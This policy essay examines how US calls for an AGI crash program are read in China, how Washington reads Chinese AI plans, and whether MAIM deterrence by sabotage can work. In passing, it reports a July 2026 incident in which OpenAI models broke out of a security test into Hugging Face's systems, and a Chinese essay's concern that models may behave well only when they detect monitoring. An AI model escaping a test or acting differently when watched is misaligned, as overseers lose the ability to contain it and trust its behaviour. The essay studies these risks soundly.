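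The article could still affect how China responds to an American call for a crash program. In the earlier example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, planners needed a confidence of 0.5 in American restraint, so a drop to 0.375 would make them race. If warnings like Qing Yuan's led them to put the danger at 72 instead of 48, they would need a confidence of only 1/3, and would hold back even at 0.375. Leaders who believe what *Qiushi* printed should therefore be harder to push into a race. But the article may not reflect what they believe, since a government that wants others to accept limits on AI also has a reason to use frightening language.

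An earlier commentary on the same website criticized Washington for doing too little about AI, which is nearly the opposite of objecting to a crash program. Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026) discussed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong argued that the United States leaves AI development to the market, pays too little attention to safety, and so risks letting AI get out of control.

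### Scholars and company heads

Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, an essay carried by a Shanghai news platform in September, comes closer to describing an American state program. Zhou argues that Washington now treats AI as a tool of national security and is giving up its long habit of leaving the industry alone. Zhou cites talks, pushed by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about leading AI companies putting roughly 5 percent of their shares into a vehicle that the government would choose. Zhou also describes Washington as driving Stargate, the privately funded data center venture, and so counts a company's project as the state's, as a Chinese reader seemed likely to do from the outset.

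Even so, Zhou does not conclude that the United States is running a crash program. The essay pairs reports that American forces used generative AI to pick targets in Iran with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic, a leading AI company, a supply-chain risk. Zhou thinks the two together reveal a deep conflict inside the US government over who controls AI. An analyst who sees Washington in conflict with its leading AI labs will find it hard to believe that it has organized them into a Manhattan Project.

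Other scholars see American statements as confirming what they already believed. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the news site Guancha that three US administrations have all started from the premise that China is their most important competitor in AI. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, traces US pressure from the first Trump administration's blacklisting of Huawei, through Biden's export controls, to reports that the second Trump administration considered banning Chinese models outright. Someone who holds this view would learn little from a call for a crash program, since by the earlier arithmetic an expected call barely changes anyone's confidence.

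Some Chinese commentators are dismissive. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that after Trump's renaming order, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that a new name does nothing about AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry. Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. The English introduction to Di's essay contrasts America's "messianic" pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese leadership that so far prefers to apply AI to particular uses. If Chinese leaders shared Di's forecast, they would see a $100 billion American program as a waste of American money and have no reason to copy it. Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the trust dilemma allows for that reaction, because in both games a state loses by holding back while its rival races.

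Chinese writers can take an interest in AGI without being alarmed about America. In November 2026 the Party-run newspaper Guangming Daily published *What Kind of AGI Do We Need?* by Fan Yaolin (2026), a researcher at a cybersecurity center under China's industry ministry. Fan accepts AGI as a goal only if people can observe it, trace its actions and restrain it. The essay rejects building AGI first and adding guardrails afterwards, because models may behave well only when they detect monitoring. Fan does not call for haste, and treats both setting records and pausing as distractions from the question of control.

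Chinese company heads talk more freely about AGI and beyond. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (October 2025) drew attention to an NBC News report that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence. Thibodeau reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If he is right, they also have less reason to believe that whoever gets there first would win a decisive military advantage, the belief that makes a rival's program frightening. The companies are also speaking to investors, customers and recruits. Their ambitions are commercial, and an American race is at most in the background.

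### The two statements that invoked the Manhattan Project

If Chinese readers responded mainly to the Manhattan Project label, the USCC's recommendation and the Genesis Mission order should have worried them most, since both texts invoke the project. The order is a legal document issued by the president, while the USCC is an advisory body.

Yet a public reply to either from a senior Chinese official is hard to find, and later commentators made little use of them. When Zhou listed signs in September 2026 that Washington was tightening its hold on AI, he included Stargate and the share proposal but not the commission's recommendation or Genesis. This is negative evidence, and Chinese officials may have discussed both at length in private. Still, data centers drew far more public comment that same month.

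Part of the explanation may be that Genesis looks ordinary from Beijing. It is a state program to speed up science with AI, and Chinese Party writers want the same thing. Yang Jianlei, one of three scholars in *Red Flag Manuscript*'s *As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?* (2026), names AI-driven research as one of the technology's main directions. Yang also counts among China's advantages its "new whole-nation system", which concentrates state resources on technologies the leadership considers vital. American readers take the words "Manhattan Project" to mean a break with normal policy, but a reader who thinks serious states normally mobilize this way may conclude only that Washington is catching up.

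The order is also fairly easy to check, because its text is public and agencies have announced how they divided the first funds. A Chinese analyst who followed both statements from the start would have seen the commission ask for a race to AGI and the president launch a science platform a year later. That should lead the analyst to give less weight to the next such call from American advisers.

Washington has also sent mixed messages. The commission's case rested on the fear that China might get there first, while Trump said, "We are leading China by a lot," in remarks that opened a June 2026 episode of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). The two statements cannot both be a good guide to what the government believes, and a skeptical listener may discount both.

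### The think tank and the data centers

The American text that did draw a strong reaction was a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that advises on defense and Asia policy but has no government authority. Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific program and a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote the report, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026.

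In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes assumes, without predicting it, that AGI is imminent or already here, and asks what would follow for the United States and China. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. He finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". One of his nine recommendations is a diplomatic channel with China on AI, with AGI on the agenda.

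Beijing would read two of the other recommendations very differently. Stokes wants Washington to run a "scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. Neither the summary nor the list of recommendations mentions bombing.

The harsher options came up in the body of the report and at an online event on September 3. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as saying that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the description would fit China equally well if the United States were ahead. At the event, Stokes said that the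 Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The options ranged from diplomacy and espionage to physical ("kinetic") attacks on the data centers that train and run Chinese AGI systems. Stokes admitted that this could lead to full-scale war between the two countries.

The next morning the Chinese news site Guancha ran the story, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*. Its headline, *"Utterly Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes Attacking Chinese Data Centers* (2026), presented the strikes as the think tank's proposal, but Stokes wanted officials to study them as an option. English-language coverage was no more careful, so the Chinese editors had not invented this reading. The article itself is more measured. It acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a decision of the US government, and it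 cites an American critic, the arms analyst William Hartung, who called attacking data centers over what they might one day be used for extremely reckless. It objects that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist Party tabloid *Global Times* and still one of China's best-known commentators, took the report much more seriously. In *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centers, Hit Back at Its Homeland*, published that same evening, Hu (2026) warned readers not to dismiss Stokes's words as a private fantasy. Stokes had been an official and might well be one again, since Washington's policy scholars move between think tanks and government. Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later ran Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. Hu concluded that Stokes speaks for a circle willing to do anything to preserve American dominance.

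Hu then argued that the United States already uses force and pressure for economic ends, citing its military action over Venezuela and its pressure on Panama to take canal ports away from a Hong Kong company. If such means fail to hold China back, he wrote, Washington might strike, provided it thought it could hit the data centers and China would not respond in kind. To deter a strike, he argued, China should treat any such attack as a declaration of war and hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific. It should also hit targets on the American mainland, using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead if necessary. He also wanted China to pass 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. The Pentagon already expects China to pass that number by 2030, and Hu hoped it would do so sooner.

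Hu's point about the revolving door is reasonable. A rival learns more from an idea when its author may hold office again than when its author is a novelist. But this shows only that ideas can move from CNAS into government, not that this one has. Hundreds of former officials write reports in Washington, many with opposing recommendations, and Hartung's criticism showed Chinese readers that the idea was contested there. The same reasoning also applies to Hu. He wrote as a private citizen and noted that officials on both sides avoid talking publicly about such a showdown, but an American analyst could answer that a former editor of a Party newspaper, writing in a country that censors its press, is unlikely to be airing a private fantasy either. Each side can then quote the other's unofficial hawks as evidence of what the other government thinks, even if neither government has commented.

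Hu asked for missiles and warheads, not for China to build AGI faster. In simple models of a race, a state that feels threatened by a rival's AI ambitions speeds up its own AI work, but here the threat was to Chinese territory, and Hu proposed a nuclear response. Plans to deter a crash program by threatening to sabotage it, such as MAIM, would have to account for this kind of response. Hu also wrote that he had made the same demand many times before. The CNAS report gave him an occasion to repeat it, so his article is poor evidence that the report changed anyone's mind about warheads.

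A day later, Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, objected more calmly. In Kankan News' *AI Expert on Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers* (2026), he said Americans had begun to treat AGI as a nuclear weapon, to be contained and prevented, when it is really a foundation for nearly all future technology, like the internet. Chessen and Martell reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" for much the same reason. Peng also thought the talk showed American impatience, which is a less alarming reading than Hu's because a merely anxious rival is less likely to attack than one with a plan.

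### Would a state project wake Beijing up?

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, has reported from conversations in China that a high-profile American state project would be the fastest way to make Beijing take AGI seriously. This forecast is untested, but it implies that the people he spoke with thought Beijing was not yet taking AGI fully seriously. That fits Stokes's finding that AGI is not China's guiding goal.

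Todd describes a different danger from the one in the trust dilemma, where a call for a crash program does harm by making planners less sure that the other side will hold back. Todd's danger could arise even if planners had always expected the Americans to race. A government that had thought of AGI as a Silicon Valley enthusiasm would see Washington commit money and prestige to it and conclude that the prize must be real. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, this corresponds to a larger first prize.

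China may read American companies' enthusiasm for AGI differently from a government program. The companies have talked about AGI for years, and it is easy to dismiss such talk as salesmanship, as Di and Jiang more or less do. It is harder to explain a government spending tens of billions of its own dollars that way, so a state project would be stronger evidence than speeches of how much Washington thinks AGI is worth. A commission's call for such a project should be much weaker evidence, because the call itself commits no money.

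Genesis is the closest thing to a test of Todd's claim. It produced no visible shock in Beijing, and a year after Trump launched it, Chinese writers were still arguing about whether American AI was a bubble. But Genesis is too small and too general for this to be much evidence of what a $100 billion program with AGI in its name would do.

### Have Chinese plans or spending moved?

The best evidence of official intentions is the fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. As Yang quotes it, the plan calls for deepening "AI+", the policy of spreading AI through industry, public services and government, and for using China's data, factories and many practical applications. Chen's summary of the plan's AI aims adds breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, domestic chips, an open-source ecosystem and greener computing. These are large, state-backed ambitions, but they describe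 a broad industrial policy, and none of them calls for concentrating the country's resources on reaching AGI as fast as possible.

The plan came after both the USCC's recommendation and the Genesis order, so the dates do not rule out American influence. But Party writers give other reasons for urgency. Yang calls dependence on foreign high-end training chips, together with immature domestic software, the country's main technical bottleneck, and argues that outside pressure, in this case a technology blockade, often spurs innovation. Yang even hopes the blockade will free China from the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity, which is close to the opposite of what a crash program would do. Beijing has a well-documented motive for self-reliance that is unrelated to American talk about AGI.

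Chinese companies' open releases also suggest that Beijing does not think it is racing for a decisive weapon. Zhou reports that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all released the full weights of leading models in the summer of 2026, so anyone could download and run them. A state that thought it was in such a race would have strong reasons to stop these releases. Beijing may instead allow them because it considers these models unimportant next to something it keeps secret, but no public evidence suggests so.

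Stokes's judgment that AGI is "moving up the priority list" in Beijing is the main sign of movement in the other direction. Even if he is right, American statements may not be the cause. Chinese leaders have also watched American models improve, seen Washington restrict the chips needed to match them, and heard their own companies announce that AGI is coming. All of these would raise AGI on the list regardless of what a commission in Washington said. Separating out the effect of American talk would require records of how Chinese planners discussed it at the time, which are not public.

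Spending is just as hard to interpret. A Chinese company may build a large data center because of customer demand, a ministry's encouragement or fear of the Americans, and the building would look the same in each case. Hu wants to speed up China's nuclear buildup, but in 2025, before Stokes published anything about AGI, the Pentagon was already forecasting more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030.

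The most visible change in the months around these statements was in diplomacy. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. When Stokes spoke on September 3, the two governments were preparing their first formal dialogue on AI safety for the middle of that month. *US Think Tank Lists "Bombing China's AI Data Centers" as an Option* (2026), from i-Media in Taiwan, called the timing contradictory. Three weeks later Beijing agreed to continue the dialogue and to open the channel for AI incidents. In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", though the Chinese record of that meeting gives few details. Chinese officials' public conduct would have been the same whether they dismissed the talk of strikes as think-tank noise or found it alarming enough to want a telephone line.

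## How does Washington read China's plans and denials?

In November 2024, as the USCC published its call for a crash program, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The Reuters story, Anna Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, probably reached far more people than the commission's 793-page report. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched the report that day for evidence behind the remark and found none. The commissioners mention AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the US race to build it. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

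Lovely, who compared the claim to the Cold War scare over a "missile gap", also caught mistakes such as repeated references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These mistakes make the commissioners look careless, but they don't show that the commissioners were wrong about China. Lovely did not say that China was holding back, though he later argued that the commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese race was fairly convincing evidence against one. That would follow if the commissioners had searched hard, but their report discusses AGI only in its recommendations, which gives little sign that they did. Lovely also relied partly on a Chinese plan from 2017, which was a poor guide to what leaders in Beijing wanted seven years later.

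Helberg was repeating something many people in Washington already believed. Kyle Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) describes a "race to the bomb" logic that took hold in the policy community, including among key Biden officials. They feared that China would upend the balance of power if it reached AGI first, and this fear became a main reason for restricting chip exports. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the growing concern about AGI inside the Biden administration to the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" and points out that the race story assumes China is sprinting too.

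### The same documents read two ways

Chan, a China analyst whose work the Brookings Institution publishes, thinks Chinese policymakers do not share this focus on AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. Both draw on many of the same Chinese texts.

| Chinese text | Chan | Jamestown Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 national AI plan, which lists research on AGI models and theories | One passing mention | A core research target |
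| Xi Jinping's April 2025 remarks on AI to the Politburo, which do not mention AGI | AGI is not the focus | A tacit endorsement of AGI as attainable |
| August 2025 "AI+" policy | About applications and adoption, with no direct reference to AGI | Makes "applied AGI" a national benchmark |
| Local governments' AGI measures | Hardly different from ordinary AI policy | Pilots for a national goal |

Part of the dispute is over translation. Chan argues that the usual Chinese term for AGI often means something closer to "general-purpose AI", as opposed to software built for one task. After the Politburo used the term at a 2023 meeting, an article in *People's Daily* explained it that way, giving the example of a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to new tasks. Many chatbots now fit that description. But the passage Chan quotes also equates the term with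 "strong AI" that reasons as people do, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI, so the article supports his argument less than he suggests.

The Jamestown Foundation's case is weakest when it relies on statements that don't mention AGI. It holds that a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions," but one could say the same of almost any ambitious speech about AI. Its better evidence comes from local governments. In 2023, Beijing's city government promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" and to pool computing power from several clouds. In April 2025, Shanghai divided AGI into subfields such as brain-inspired and embodied intelligence. Anhui province backed a competition with more than 300 teams. These officials seem to want AGI, or at least to be seen as wanting it. Still, spreading subsidies across provinces and contests is no more typical of a crash program than splitting the Genesis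 money among 278 projects.

### Several races, or one?

Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his testimony to a House committee in April 2026, argues that Chinese companies and officials are instead running several races at once. They want models that need less computing power, wide use of AI at home and abroad, and AI built into robots, cars and factories. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this partly to Beijing's policies and partly to constraints on Chinese industry. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. "If everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI," Chan told the committee, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

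Beijing may emphasize AI adoption because it cannot win at the frontier, but American Affairs, a policy journal, raises the possibility that the emphasis is sincere. Companies' behavior during a chip shortage can't settle this, because a company that wants AGI but lacks chips will also work on efficiency and cheap uses. The government's decisions when chips are available are better evidence. Chan notes that Beijing did not rush to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, and instead balanced imports against protecting its own chipmakers. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken the chips, while one that expected AGI in fifteen years might well have turned some away to build up a domestic supply. The evidence therefore counts against a sprint more than against a long race.

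Chan thinks China does have something like a Manhattan Project, but for semiconductors. He says American restrictions on Huawei and then the 2022 and 2023 export controls "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". This bears on whether American behavior makes China race, though controls that cut off supplies are much harder to ignore than an advisory body's recommendation. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the AI developer Anthropic, disputes even that effect, noting that China launched its big chip programs years before the controls. Both can be right, because the controls could have made existing programs more urgent.

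In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes of CNAS looked at China's intentions through four lenses and concluded that its approach is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. He added that AGI might never become the country's guiding goal. This summary is sensible, since China's founders, ministries and provinces want different things, but it is hard to disprove because a mix can fit almost any new fact. To learn from events, an analyst would need to estimate how much of the mix is a push for AGI and revise that estimate as evidence came in.

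The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has also shifted its emphasis, but it is no less worried about China. In a March 2026 paper, its staff described Chinese companies using open models in factories and collecting industrial data from them, which gives the companies an advantage that depends less and less on the best chips. That is close to Chan's account, although the staff found it alarming. A chapter title in the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) refers to China's "Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights", meaning everything from chips to finished models.

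### Hawks and founders

Not every hawk thinks China is racing to AGI. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Daniel Remler (2026), who used to work on AI policy at the State Department, argues that Washington should judge Chinese systems by what they can already do, not by how far they trail American ones. He says rankings breed complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. He fears the Communist Party's use of ordinary AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and influence abroad, whether or not Beijing is pursuing AGI. Evidence that Beijing puts adoption first would not reassure him, because he thinks wider use "extends the party's reach".

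Anthropic also avoids some of the usual language, warning that calling the competition a race falsely implies a finish line. But it expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. In its bad scenario, Washington does nothing and China catches up or moves ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from these measures, which is a reason to check its figures but does not refute them. The Wire China carried a sharper criticism, describing the race to AGI as one between American companies "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

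The hawks get their best quotations from the heads of Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI". Moonshot's founder says he chose the company's name because reaching AGI is its moonshot. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI a certainty and only the starting point for a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. The head of MiniMax, which also says it is pursuing AGI, attended a meeting with China's premier in early 2026.

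Whether these statements tell us anything about the state depends on how closely one ties companies to the Party. Remler points to a 2017 law that obliges all organizations and citizens to help with intelligence work, and concludes that any Chinese company can serve as an instrument of state power. The Jamestown Foundation goes further and cites Alibaba's statement as a sign of what "the Party-state" now believes. Zhou Li drew the same kind of inference about the United States from Stargate. The law gives Beijing the power to turn Alibaba's ambition into a national program, but it doesn't show that Beijing has done so. Chan draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the founders' openness, reasoning that a government hiding an AGI program would have told them to keep quiet.

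Chinese founders and Americans also expect different outcomes. Chan finds that Chinese executives rarely offer the short timelines common in the United States, and that they don't expect the first country to reach AGI to win everything. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argues that once someone shows that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. A company that believes this can still want AGI badly, but it has less reason to take wild risks to get there first.

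### When everything counts as proof

Readers can easily fit opposite facts into one story, as an episode in the autumn of 2026 shows. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan Ho-him, Associated Press, 2026) reports that on October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft could restrict models with at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed. On November 10 the USCC listed the proposal among its headlines as a "New Tool in U.S.-China Tech Competition".

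Ten days later, two House committees attacked China for giving models away. Their joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published with the announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), found that China deliberately releases open-weight models to make other countries dependent. The committees compare the models to cheap Huawei equipment, which American carriers bought for years and Congress later had to pay to remove.

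Both readings could be correct, since Beijing might let companies give away cheaper models to win customers while holding back the best. But observers who see opening models as a trap and closing them as a weapon cannot learn anything about Beijing's intentions from either unless they say in advance which models they expect it to open and when.

An analyst who reads Chinese leaders' open talk about AGI as ambition and their silence as secrecy, and becomes more worried in either case, has made a mistake in reasoning, whatever China is doing. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China has a hidden crash program, and that its leaders would talk openly about AGI with probability 0.6 if they had one and 0.4 if they did not. Hearing such talk should raise the estimate to about 39 percent, and silence should lower it to about 22 percent.

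A formal Chinese denial of an AGI crash program is hard to find, since Beijing mostly just describes other goals. If Beijing did issue one, it would be easy to make whether or not it was true. If states with and without a program would both issue a denial nine times in ten, it should leave the estimated chance of a Chinese program at 30 percent. A denial would be evidence of a program only if states without one seldom denied such accusations, which is unlikely when Americans have been making this one in public since 2024.

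Some hawkish readers treat Chinese denials and reassurances as signs of deceit. Anthropic takes Chinese executives' complaints that chip shortages hurt them as confirmation that export controls work, and says the officials and state media who call the controls futile are probably trying to influence American policy. This is partly reasonable, because admissions of weakness tend to be more credible than boasts. But the executives want American chips, so their complaints serve their interests too. Remler writes that Beijing's undefined talk of "AI safety" abroad masks an authoritarian idea of safety at home. He has evidence for this in Chinese rules that require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values". But if every Chinese statement about safety were a mask, *Qiushi*'s November 2026 warning about loss of human control would carry no information.

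### What would count against each reading

Chan is unusual in naming what would change his mind. He wrote in February 2026 that he would take notice if Beijing rushed to import chips, took over data centers from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, or moved toward closed models. He saw no sign of any of these at the time.

The October export proposal goes only part of the way toward the last of Chan's indicators, because it is a draft, covers only exports, and would restrict them rather than ban them. The commerce ministry said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on the July AI conference in Shanghai, found that the heads of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models, though the press had already reported that Beijing was considering restrictions. An American who distrusts the ministry's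 explanation can watch what Moonshot and Alibaba release next. If they keep publishing the weights of their largest models, the adoption reading remains plausible. If they stop but keep publishing the weights of smaller models, that would fit safety worries, commercial motives and a race about equally well, so Chan's other indicators would matter more.

Centralized computing is probably the best of these indicators, since a crash program needs most of the available chips to work for one developer. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, but argued that the total matters less than whether China can concentrate enough chips. American readers could easily mistake ordinary planning for such concentration. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes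 Beijing taking back control over where data centers get built, largely because local officials had wasted money on ones with no customers. Controlling where provinces build data centers does not by itself give the chips to one laboratory.

The belief that AGI is already central to Chinese strategy needs separate tests. Evidence of adoption may not count against it, because its supporters can argue, as the Jamestown Foundation does, that adoption and frontier research support each other. The belief would be weakened if officials earned promotion and funding only for putting AI to use, or if the "AI+" milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 measured only that. Remler's view that companies cannot refuse the Party would be weakened if Chinese developers turned down military work and went unpunished. He already concedes that "practical friction" slows the army's use of civilian AI. Helberg's claim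 is the hardest to test because he never said what the race consisted of.

### The cost of racing against nobody

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a project whose leaders falsely believe they are in a race will accept greater risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leaders of an American project could finish a system now with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, or spend six more months on tests that would cut that chance to 4 percent. They think there is a 10 percent chance that China would get there first during those months, which they consider just as bad. Waiting then seems to carry a total risk of about 14 percent, so they go ahead. If the real chance of China getting there first was 1 percent, waiting would have carried a risk of only about 5 percent, and their mistake doubled the risk to everyone, including the Chinese.

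Underestimating the chance that China is racing can't start a race, as a false belief that it is racing can, but it is still dangerous. If the leaders put the chance at 1 percent when it was really 10, they would wait, and the danger would be 14 percent instead of 10. The example therefore supports spending a good deal to find out whether China is racing, rather than simply assuming that it isn't. It also supports being suspicious of people who are certain without having looked.

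Anthropic also expects that if Chinese labs were close behind or level, companies in both countries would release models faster and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It wants to prevent this with a larger American lead. But companies cut corners based on how close they think their rival is, and Anthropic's own figures give them reason to be patient. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic would reply that American models are only several months ahead despite this gap, because Chinese labs get around export controls and learn from American models. That is a clearer argument for tighter controls than for hurrying.

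Better official information might help. The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require cabinet secretaries to report to Congress every year on China's advanced AI capabilities, including the chips Huawei and Cambricon design. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a report on China's AI industry twice a year. Counts of chips and models would correct some exaggerations, but a country can have many of both without running a crash program. To test a claim like Helberg's, the reports would also have to cover who controls the largest Chinese computing clusters and what they are used to train.

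## Why does deterrence by sabotage need rivals' projects to be visible?

If American officials became convinced that China was running a crash program, they would still have to decide how to respond. The USCC recommended racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed threatening to sabotage the program before it could succeed, and accepting that China would make the same threat against an American one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. They called the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

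MAIM threatens to stop a project before it delivers anything, so the state making the threat has to find the project, work out what it is for and judge how close it is to success. The other state also has to believe that it can do this. Nuclear deterrence instead threatens to punish an attack, and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes.

### The argument in five steps

| Step | What someone has to see |
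|---|---|
| A lead in AI could be decisive | How wide the gap between the two states is |
| Both states know this | What the other side's leaders believe |
| The state that is behind detects a bid for dominance | What the project is for and how near it is to success |
| It threatens to disrupt the project | Where the project is and what it depends on |
| The state that is ahead drops the bid | That its rival is watching, and would also notice restraint |

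The case for a decisive lead rests on what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors with little human supervision. A country only months ahead in ordinary AI research could gain an overwhelming lead by starting a recursion first. If it lost control of the resulting AI, its rival would be in danger too, so the rival has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

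In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, stresses that the gap between the United States and China matters more than when either reaches superintelligence. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power. Delaney thinks China will track American progress closely, since it has capable spies and American laboratories probably cannot keep them out. He also points out that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than finding out how far it has advanced.

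Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. Public statements by Chinese writers and company heads give this only mixed support, because many of them do not expect the first country with AGI to win everything. A government that shares their view will not look for a bid for dominance, so it cannot deter one. MAIM therefore works better when Beijing is alarmed, and Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race to superintelligence among the policies that suit a supporter of MAIM. A loud American call for a crash program might raise that concern unintentionally. In a trust dilemma, though, the same alarm would push Beijing toward racing.

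Detecting a bid for dominance takes the most information, since neither a large data center nor a fast-growing AI industry is such a bid in itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that range from covert interference with training to physical damage, and all of them require knowing where the project is and what would stop it. Deterrence also requires the state considering a bid to expect detection and disruption, because perfectly secret spying can warn a government but deters nobody until the other side suspects it.

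Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to work because rivals would act rather than accept permanent inferiority or the risk that the Americans lose control of their system. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence for the same reason, arguing that its supporters wrongly assume rivals would accept these outcomes. They expect a push for monopoly to bring hostile countermeasures and make the United States less secure. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that other states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense.

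Proponents of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) do not want the United States to slow down in general. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist and one of MAIM's main critics, explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the original strategy combined MAIM with two other aims, stopping AI capabilities from spreading uncontrolled and ensuring that nobody else reaches superintelligence first. A Chinese analyst would have trouble telling whether the United States was trying to keep others from getting there first or making its own bid, since it would build the same data centers at about the same speed in either case.

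### What an announcement, a secret program and a promise do to the threat

An example with invented numbers shows how much the threat depends on the rival being able to see the project. Suppose a finished superintelligence project is worth 100 points to the state that builds it, losing the project to sabotage is worth −50, and not trying is worth 0. If *q* is the probability that the rival disrupts the project in time, the expected value of racing is 100(1 − *q*) − 50*q*. The threat deters only when this value is negative, which requires *q* to be above 2/3.

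To disrupt the project, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to act, and succeed. If the last two steps each have a 0.9 chance, then the chance of disruption, *q*, is 0.81 times the chance of noticing, and the threat deters only if the chance of noticing is above about 0.82. The table gives some cases.

| The state's program | Chance that the rival notices in time | Chance of disruption (*q*) | Value of racing |
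|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1 | 0.81 | −22 |
| Unannounced but badly hidden | 0.9 | 0.73 | −9 |
| Well hidden | 0.5 | 0.41 | +39 |
| Well hidden behind a promise the rival believes | 0.2 | 0.16 | +76 |

The rival's determination and capability are the same in every row, and only what it can see changes. An announcement gives the rival the warning it needs to act on its threat, along with a target. It may also make sabotage easier to justify at home and abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect that to change as officials grasp the danger. A government that declared it was racing for dominance would speed that change.

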